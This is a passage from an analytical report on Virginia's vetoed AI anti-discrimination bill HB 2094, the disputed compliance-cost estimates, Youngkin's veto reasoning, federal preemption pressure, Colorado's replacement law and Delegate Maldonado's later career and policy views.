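On February 20, Thierer and his colleague Robert Melvin wrote to Youngkin asking him to veto the bill. The R Street Institute's *Letter to Virginia Governor Glenn Youngkin in Opposition to VA HB 2094* (2025) warns of "frivolous litigation", but the enrolled bill allows no private lawsuits. The letter describes HB 2094 as built on the European Union's "failed regulatory model".

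CSIS compared HB 2094 with the EU's AI Act and found that the bill borrowed several European concepts and nearly copied the EU's labelling rules for synthetic content, but imposed much lighter duties. By its count, the EU act has nine requirements for each high-risk system and ten more for the company that builds it, while HB 2094 had two obligations for developers. The EU act also regulates how the product is built, including its accuracy and cybersecurity, whereas HB 2094 regulated what companies did and disclosed.

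Other opponents described a much broader bill than the one that passed. In *Opposition to Virginia HB2094* (2025), ALEC Action, a conservative group that works with state legislators, warned that the bill's definitions could cover "nearly all modern computing software" that uses machine learning or algorithms. The definition of an AI system was broad, but the bill's duties applied only to high-risk systems. Those did not include spam filters or programs that recommend films, which don't make decisions about matters such as housing.

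Instead of passing HB 2094, Thierer wanted Virginia to amend existing laws where they failed to cover algorithms. He also pointed to Utah, which had created a "sandbox" where companies develop AI applications in partnership with the state.

### The $30 million estimate

Accounts of the veto often put the cost of compliance at nearly $30 million. The law firm Ogletree Deakins, in the National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025), attributes the figure to unnamed "industry analysts." In *Virginia’s Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025), also in the National Law Review, the law firm Jackson Lewis includes the figure in a summary of Youngkin's veto message. A reader would assume it came from the governor, but the message contains no cost figure.

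The "nearly $30 million" figure most likely came from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, but the group's number was ten times higher. Its chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that, according to the group's analysis, complying could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million. CIO Dive gives the same total and dates the analysis to February. Someone may have misplaced a decimal point, since $29 million is "nearly $30 million". Or the smaller number may have covered only developers, as Ogletree Deakins' wording suggests, and the larger one everybody.

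Neither Kovacevich nor CIO Dive explains how the group reached $290 million. Estimates of this kind usually multiply the hours of work per company by an hourly wage and then by the number of companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, describes how economists did this for two sets of California privacy rules with similar duties:

- A risk assessment takes 120 hours at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business.
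- Changes to automated decision-making take 240 to 360 hours at $91.14 an hour, or $21,874 to $32,810.

At the higher figure, complying with the two sets of rules would cost a business about $39,600 in the first year. At that rate, $30 million would cover the costs of about 760 businesses, and $290 million about 7,300. The total depends heavily on how many Virginia companies the bill covered, which nobody could know while the meaning of "principal basis" was in dispute. Rinehart calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable" even when economists publish their method.

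The Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), which also opposed the bill, put the cost at $10,000 to $500,000 a year for a small business and possibly over $10 million for a large corporation. These figures are hard to reconcile with the others, since just 29 corporations paying $10 million each would account for the whole $290 million.

The best-documented cost is the cost to the state. The attorney general's office estimated in a fiscal statement from the Virginia Legislative Information System that it would need three more staff at $425,475 a year. Thierer fairly complained that no state agency had studied the wider effect on business, but without such a study, opponents also had little basis for their own cost totals.

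### The veto message

Youngkin vetoed the bill on March 24, the last day he could act on it. *Governor's Veto* (Governor of Virginia, 2025) contains four short paragraphs of argument, and most of the argument follows points that industry groups had already made to him. It describes the AI industry as "taking off", a phrase from a speech by Vice President JD Vance that R Street had quoted in its letter, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

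Youngkin wrote that many existing laws protect consumers from discriminatory practices and misuse of data. Kovacevich and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had said much the same, and the Chamber added that the legislature had never checked whether current Virginia law covered the harm. They were right that discrimination by algorithm was already illegal, and HB 2094 was written on that assumption.

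Existing law mostly lacked a way to find the discrimination. Ogletree Deakins noted after the veto that Virginia law would not explicitly require companies to assess their algorithms, adopt new disclosure methods or run risk programs. Brianna January of Chamber of Progress argued that it is often hard to tell whether discrimination comes from a system's training data or from the person who approves its decision. If so, that is a reason to make companies keep records of how their systems perform. Youngkin's first premise is therefore true but doesn't show that the bill was unnecessary.

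Youngkin also claimed that the bill's "rigid framework" couldn't keep up with a fast-moving industry. Some parts were fixed, such as the required contents of an impact assessment, but others would have changed over time, because the bill referred to the "latest version" of the federal and international standards and let the attorney general recognize others. What counts as "reasonable" care also changes as testing gets cheaper. Thierer had made nearly the opposite objection, that the bill's terms were too open-ended. A company could face both problems if vague terms determined whether it had to produce a fixed set of documents.

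Youngkin's objection about small firms was stronger, because the enrolled bill did not exempt them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce contrasted this with Virginia's privacy law, which exempts most small businesses. The Chamber also reported that 98% of small businesses use some AI-enabled tool, but few such tools make decisions about loans or housing, so the figure has little bearing on HB 2094.

The burden would have fallen on somewhat different firms from those Youngkin described. He emphasized startups, and a startup that sells AI is usually a developer. HB 2094 required more of deployers, such as a small landlord or a private college. A deployer could have avoided all of its duties by having someone seriously consider each decision, which would have taken little staff time at a company making a few decisions a month.

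Youngkin could also have fixed this problem without a veto. Andrews had reported that he could return the bill with amendments and that Maldonado was open to further changes. One obvious amendment would have been an exemption for small deployers, like Colorado's.

The veto message offers little support for the prediction that Virginia would lose jobs and investment. Youngkin listed his administration's record, including help in launching 10,000 startups, and wrote that the bill would undermine it, but he didn't estimate the loss. Kovacevich had warned of Virginia turning from an AI hub "into a ghost town". He cited the state's data centers, but the bill excluded data storage, networking and web hosting from its high-risk category. He also pointed out that Colorado's legislators were considering weakening their act. That was a sign of political doubts, but the act had not yet taken effect,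 so it provided no evidence of how such a law affects employment.

Moving out of Virginia would not have helped a company much. The bill applied to anyone doing business in the state, so a developer that moved to North Carolina would have kept the same duties as long as it sold to Virginia landlords. Companies might instead have stopped offering some products in Virginia. Youngkin did mention the "availability of innovative technology", and reduced availability was a more plausible risk than jobs leaving the state.

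He also argued that the state already had responsible AI governance through Executive Order 30, which he signed in January 2024. The order required the state's information technology agency to write standards for AI in executive branch agencies, and the agency published them that June. The order also set up a task force of executives, academics and former public servants to advise on further safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *Critics of Virginia AI bill claim economy is at risk* (2025) quotes Youngkin as saying the standards would ensure safe use "across all state agencies and departments".

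The veto message accurately describes the order as covering the executive branch, so the order could not replace HB 2094, which covered private companies and left government out. The order does affect businesses that sell AI to the state, because those products must meet its standards, but it has no bearing on how a landlord screens tenants or how a private employer chooses whom to interview.

Maldonado had already given another reason for preferring a statute. She told the *Virginia Mercury* that the task force was helpful but that she wanted requirements that "don't expire depending on who's in office". Youngkin had less than a year left as governor.

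### Maldonado's response

Maldonado said in a statement that she was disappointed and that HB 2094 "would have ensured that artificial intelligence could not be used to discriminate" in housing, health care, education and other areas. The bill required only reasonable care, and Pluribus News quotes Gedye's reply that many companies could have evaded it in practice.

She made a better argument when she described writing the bill as a balance between "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed". The final text supports that description. Her concessions to business left in much of what the advocates disliked, and she lost their support. The main business groups still asked for a veto, and the concessions did not win over the governor.

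Maldonado seems to have expected the result. In a radio interview the week before, she said she was prepared to bring the bill back the next year, and compared AI with social media, which she thought lawmakers had waited too long to regulate. On April 2, when the legislature reconvened, the House sustained the veto.

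## Maldonado's views and state AI regulation after the veto

Maldonado had said she would bring her bill back in 2026, and the November 2025 election seemed to improve its chances. Abigail Spanberger's win in the governor's race gave Democrats the governor's office as well as both legislative chambers. Maldonado nevertheless planned a smaller bill than the one Youngkin had vetoed.

### Her plan for a narrower bill

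She described the plan on November 14, 2025, in *Virginia Lawmaker Reveals Plan to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, an interview with the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The new version of HB 2094 would apply only to health care and would still cover impact assessments. She said federal threats to block state AI laws had forced legislators to change their approach. Her first priority was now disclosure, so that people would know what data companies collect about them and whether they could keep it out of the training data for large language models.

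Health care was an awkward sector to choose because HB 2094 exempted telehealth companies and most AI recommendations that a clinician must act on. A health care bill with the same exemptions would have covered very little.

Maldonado also told the firm that some audit provisions in her past legislation had seemed too onerous, and that she had worked on them with chambers of commerce and nonprofits. She said few people know how to audit an AI system, so government and industry would have to build that capacity together. HB 2094 had passed without its original outside-audit requirement, and by November she seemed to accept that the requirement had been premature.

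Maldonado was cautious about letting individuals sue. She said Democrats had lost full control of the state government once before, after passing a lot of legislation quickly. She could imagine private lawsuits over companion chatbots used by children, and expected more debate about whether enforcement by the attorney general was enough.

Maldonado wanted companies to build fast and compete "while we're also protecting" people. She added that just because an industry can do something "doesn't mean that it should". She took a similar position on HB 2094, which would have let companies launch high-risk systems without permission but required them to check for discrimination first.

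David Walton, a lawyer at the firm, thought a federal ban on state AI laws should not apply to bills like hers. He believed the Trump administration cared about the race with China, and that rules on uses such as hiring would not affect it. But the president's order the following month singled out Colorado's law, which covers those uses.

### Federal pressure on the states

Federal pressure on state AI regulation had built up over a year. On January 20, 2025, two weeks after Maldonado filed HB 2094, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main executive order on AI. Three days later he told federal agencies to remove barriers to AI development. Neither step affected state law. In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws, a form of preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. The Senate voted 99–1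 on July 1 to remove the moratorium.

Trump then tried to get a similar result without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that called for a single national standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this one relied mainly on lawsuits and federal funding. According to VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026), a federal task force could sue states over laws it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department would withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. Virginia had almost $1.5 billion at stake.

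### What happened in the 2026 session

Cliff Hayes, the Democrat who chaired the House technology committee, required that AI bills not conflict with the state's privacy law, cost the state much money or clash with Trump's order. HB 2094 would have had trouble meeting the last two requirements, because the attorney general's office would have needed more staff to enforce it and the order named the Colorado act on which Maldonado had modelled the bill.

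Maldonado does not appear to have filed the health care version of HB 2094. Her closest bill was HB 668, summarized in VPAP's *Mental health service providers; use of artificial intelligence system, civil penalty* (2026). It would have let therapists use AI for administrative and other support but barred AI from providing therapy without a therapist. The bill would have limited one use of AI without creating a general duty to look for discrimination.

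Her other technology bills did little better. The table lists the ones most closely related to AI and data, with statuses from VPAP's *Michelle Maldonado* and, for HB 713, LegiList's *HB 713* (2026).

| Bill | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| HB 635 | Chatbots that could encourage children to harm themselves or others | Continued to 2027 |
| HB 638 | Regulation of data brokers | Did not leave the House |
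| HB 654 | Consent for processing biometric data | Killed |
| HB 668 | AI in mental health services | Killed |
| HB 669 | Chatbots posing as licensed professionals | Killed |
| HB 713, with Delegate Thomas | Disclosure by developers of base AI models | Failed in February |

She had more success with bills against financial fraud. Her bills on gift card offenses and on licensing cryptocurrency kiosks both passed.

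Maldonado had expected HB 635, the chatbot bill, to be fairly safe because Trump's order let states legislate on child safety. She also doubted that the order was constitutional. Then the White House objected to a Utah bill that included child safety rules. The Republican-sponsored bill would have made large AI developers publish plans for protecting children who use their chatbots, according to JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026). The Virginia committee continued HB 635 to 2027 by voice vote on February 9. Maldonado later told VPM News that the House was being practical about "how far do we lean in", given the risk that the federal government would target Virginia.

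Trump's order was only part of the explanation. WVTF's *Virginia legislators take first look at possible AI laws* (2025) reports that Hayes was already urging a "measured" approach in September 2025, three months before Trump signed the order. In February Hayes told VPM News that many of the AI bills were premature and technically unsound. The order probably gave a cautious chairman a stronger reason to wait, and the threat to broadband money made it harder for sponsors to argue with him. Senator Stella Pekarsky, a fellow Democrat, objected that legislators shouldn't act "from a position of fear".

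A spokesperson for Governor Spanberger said her office was working with sponsors to protect workers, keep Virginia attractive to business and take account of federal actions that put the broadband money at risk. Youngkin's departure had removed one obstacle to a high-risk AI bill, but Spanberger had not made such a bill a priority.

### HB 797

HB 797 was the broadest AI bill to become law in Virginia that year. Hayes sponsored it, not Maldonado, and it was not a new version of HB 2094. As filed in January, it would have had the state's information technology agency license "independent verification organizations", private bodies that check whether AI systems follow good practice for preventing injury and property damage. A new safety board would have advised the agency on licensing. Nothing in VPAP (2026) indicates that the bill addressed discrimination.

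In late February a Senate committee proposed replacing the licensing scheme with a study by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, where Maldonado had worked on her own bills. Hayes later said in WVTF's *Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia* (2026) that he had turned the bill into a study because of Trump's order and the broadband money. Spanberger signed the bill on April 8. The commission had to report by November 1, 2026 on what other states do and what a verification system would cost. If it recommended a verification system, it also had to consider whether a state agency could run the licensing.

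FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) records that Maldonado voted for HB 797 in an 18–4 roll call. The bill also fit her November remarks about the shortage of qualified auditors, since licensing verifiers would be one way to train and vet them. Neither the vote nor the remarks show that she was an author of the bill.

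### Colorado replaces its AI act

Colorado's 2024 act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026, and then repealed it that May.

Governor Jared Polis had been asking lawmakers to revise the act for two years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026). A task force he convened worked on a replacement for six months. Meanwhile, federal pressure increased. Trump's order described the act as "excessive State regulation", according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026). In April 2026 the AI company xAI challenged the act in federal court, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On April 27 a judge temporarily blocked enforcement.

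Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 14, two weeks after its introduction. It had passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, much wider margins than HB 2094 received. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 act and sat with Maldonado on the multistate group's steering committee, also sponsored the replacement. Its duties begin on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

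The new law dropped the duties that Virginia had copied. Companies no longer have to use reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management program or complete impact assessments. Most of what remains tells individuals about a decision and lets them challenge it:

- notice that the company uses automated technology in the decision, which a prominent public posting can satisfy
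- a plain description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome
- a way to correct inaccurate personal data
- human review of the decision, if commercially reasonable

The law imposes lighter duties than HB 2094 would have, but it covers far more decisions. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when an output "materially influences" a decision, meaning that it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. A landlord whose manager weighs a tenant score with the rest of the file would have had no duties under HB 2094, but would have them in Colorado if the score affected the result.

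The text also specifies how much human attention counts as meaningful, which HB 2094 left open. A Colorado reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must look at the primary evidence, and must not "default to the system output". A manager who approves a list of rejections without reading it would plainly fail this standard. However, Colorado uses this definition for appeals, so a company can't avoid the law by having someone review each initial decision.

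The law also covers prices and terms bad enough to limit someone's access to a home or a loan, whereas Virginia's House committee deleted "cost or terms" from HB 2094. It protects employees as well as job applicants and includes decisions about pay, points that HB 2094 left uncertain.

The main loss is the requirement to check for discrimination before a system goes into use. A rejected tenant in Colorado will be able to learn that a score counted against her and correct a wrong eviction record, but she won't be able to see whether the score rejects Black applicants more often than white applicants with similar finances. An impact assessment might have found that pattern, but the new law doesn't require companies to do one. Existing discrimination law still applies, and the new act sets out how courts should divide fault between developers and deployers.

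### Did Virginia's veto influence other states?

Youngkin's veto came before most of these changes, but there is little evidence that it caused them. Polis was already unhappy with Colorado's act in 2024. The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to wider worries about overregulation, citing Trump's efforts against state laws and a European agreement to delay the EU's AI Act. It doesn't mention Virginia. If anything, Colorado influenced Virginia, since opponents of HB 2094 had pointed to Colorado's doubts as a reason for a veto.

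Virginia's veto could not have caused Texas to narrow its AI bill. In February 2025, Giovanni Capriglione's HB 1709, which would have banned algorithmic discrimination, had the highest national profile of any state AI bill, according to Transparency Coalition's *Legislative update* (2025). Capriglione dropped it in March, before Youngkin acted, for a bill mainly about state government's own use of AI. Governor Greg Abbott signed the narrower bill that June. It bans using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, but an unequal result alone doesn't prove intent. The mortgage models in the Lehigh experiment would probably not break such a rule, because nobody designed them to reject Black applicants.

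When Youngkin vetoed HB 2094, Connecticut's governor was also threatening to veto a similar bill, which James Maroney had revived for 2025. That bill passed the state Senate in the spring but died without a House vote. Pluribus News lists similar bills in 15 other states and reports that those in Georgia, Hawaii, Maryland, New Mexico and Vermont were dead or nearly dead within days of Youngkin's veto. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, blamed short legislative sessions and budget crises, and denied that opinion was turning against such laws.

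Scherer's explanation fits some of the early failures but fits 2026 poorly. A state with a short session can try again the next year, but Colorado repealed a law it had already passed. Pluribus News expected the veto to encourage opponents of regulation, and it may have done so. But their strongest tools in 2026 were a federal lawsuit and the threat to broadband funds, and neither depended on what Virginia had done.

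### Maldonado's move to ITIF

Maldonado left the House of Delegates on May 31, 2026, partway through her third term. In Dogwood's *Virginia delegate resigning for tech policy job; special election coming*, she said that both her parents were seriously ill, that she had to return to full-time work to support the family, and that she had struggled to find an employer who would let her keep her seat. She said she was "heartbroken" to leave and blamed legislators' low pay for driving people out of office. She didn't cite HB 2094 or the stalled AI bills as a reason for leaving.

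The next day the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation announced her as associate director of AI policy. She works in its Center for Data Innovation, which had criticized HB 2094's uneven exemptions. ITIF has also backed federal limits on state AI laws, which is hard to reconcile with her career writing such laws. She didn't address this in the statement ITIF published with the appointment. She said that policymakers need frameworks that "both address legitimate risks and support continued innovation", which is compatible with her remarks as a delegate.

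Her signed work since then mostly concerns other subjects. ITIF summarizes an August 3 article in which she asks Congress to pass a statute defining when the government may shut down an AI model, with clear standards and proportionate safeguards. The temporary shutdown of two Anthropic models had shown how uncertain that authority was. In 2025 she had likewise preferred a state law to Youngkin's task force because she wanted rules that outlast an administration. But HB 2094 would have restrained companies, while a shutdown statute would mainly restrain the government.

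On August 28 she argued against defining "frontier" models, the most advanced ones, by a fixed amount of computing power. She favours a definition based on what models can do, which would change as they improve and would limit regulation to those posing exceptional risks. HB 2094 instead classified a system by the decision it made, so a simple tenant-screening model could be high-risk while a far more capable chatbot was not. Someone could consistently support both approaches, because frontier rules address dangerous capabilities and HB 2094 addressed unfair decisions.

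Comments to the European Commission on copyright, listed among her publications in June, come closer to conflicting with her case for HB 2094. They argue that regulators should leave beneficial uses of AI alone where current law already covers the harm in question. Youngkin gave much the same reason for his veto. Maldonado could reply that HB 2094 would have restricted no use of AI and only required companies to check for discrimination that was already illegal. The comments are also about copyright, and a think tank's submission may express the institution's view more than its author's. ITIF's summaries of her work don't mention HB 2094 or report any change in her support for it.

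She still sees some role for the states. In October she recommended that they adopt a common framework for judging data center projects, including who should pay for new infrastructure and whether public incentives are justified.

### Virginia's plans for 2027

Hayes promised in May that Virginia would have new AI rules in time for 2027, particularly on children's use of chatbots. The technology commission then produced a report on chatbots. Its chief policy analyst, Kira Allmann, discussed the report with Hendrix (2026) for *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*. In early October lawmakers approved priorities for regulating chatbots. *Virginia lawmakers hope to change the way we chat with AI bots* (Thompson, 2026) lists child safety, parental controls and mental health. These are close to the aims of Maldonado's HB 635, though she is no longer in the legislature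 to sponsor it.

In December 2025, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the legislature's research and oversight agency, ordered a second, broader study. It covered private companies as well as state agencies and asked where regulation might be needed. JLARC's resolution, *Artificial Intelligence in the Commonwealth* (2025), includes "perpetuating discrimination and inequality" among the risks of AI. Adam Thierer had complained in 2025 that no state agency had studied HB 2094's wider effect on business, and work of this kind could give the next bill a better factual basis.

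The audit commission issued its recommendations on October 13, 2026. According to *Report calls for more expertise to regulate AI's use within state government* (Dickens, 2026), the commission also wanted more expertise for drafting AI laws, and several lawmakers from Southwest Virginia expected action in the 2027 session. The same day, *Delegate* (Kutner, 2026) reported that Hayes predicted Virginia would regulate AI in 2027.

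Hayes's prediction carries some weight because he chairs the committee that stopped most of the 2026 bills. Chatbot rules look much more likely than a revival of HB 2094, because lawmakers have already agreed on priorities for them. Federal policy could still change the plan. Spanberger was pressing Congress for AI guardrails in September, and WVTF reported in May that it was still unclear whether the federal broadband money would arrive before 2027.
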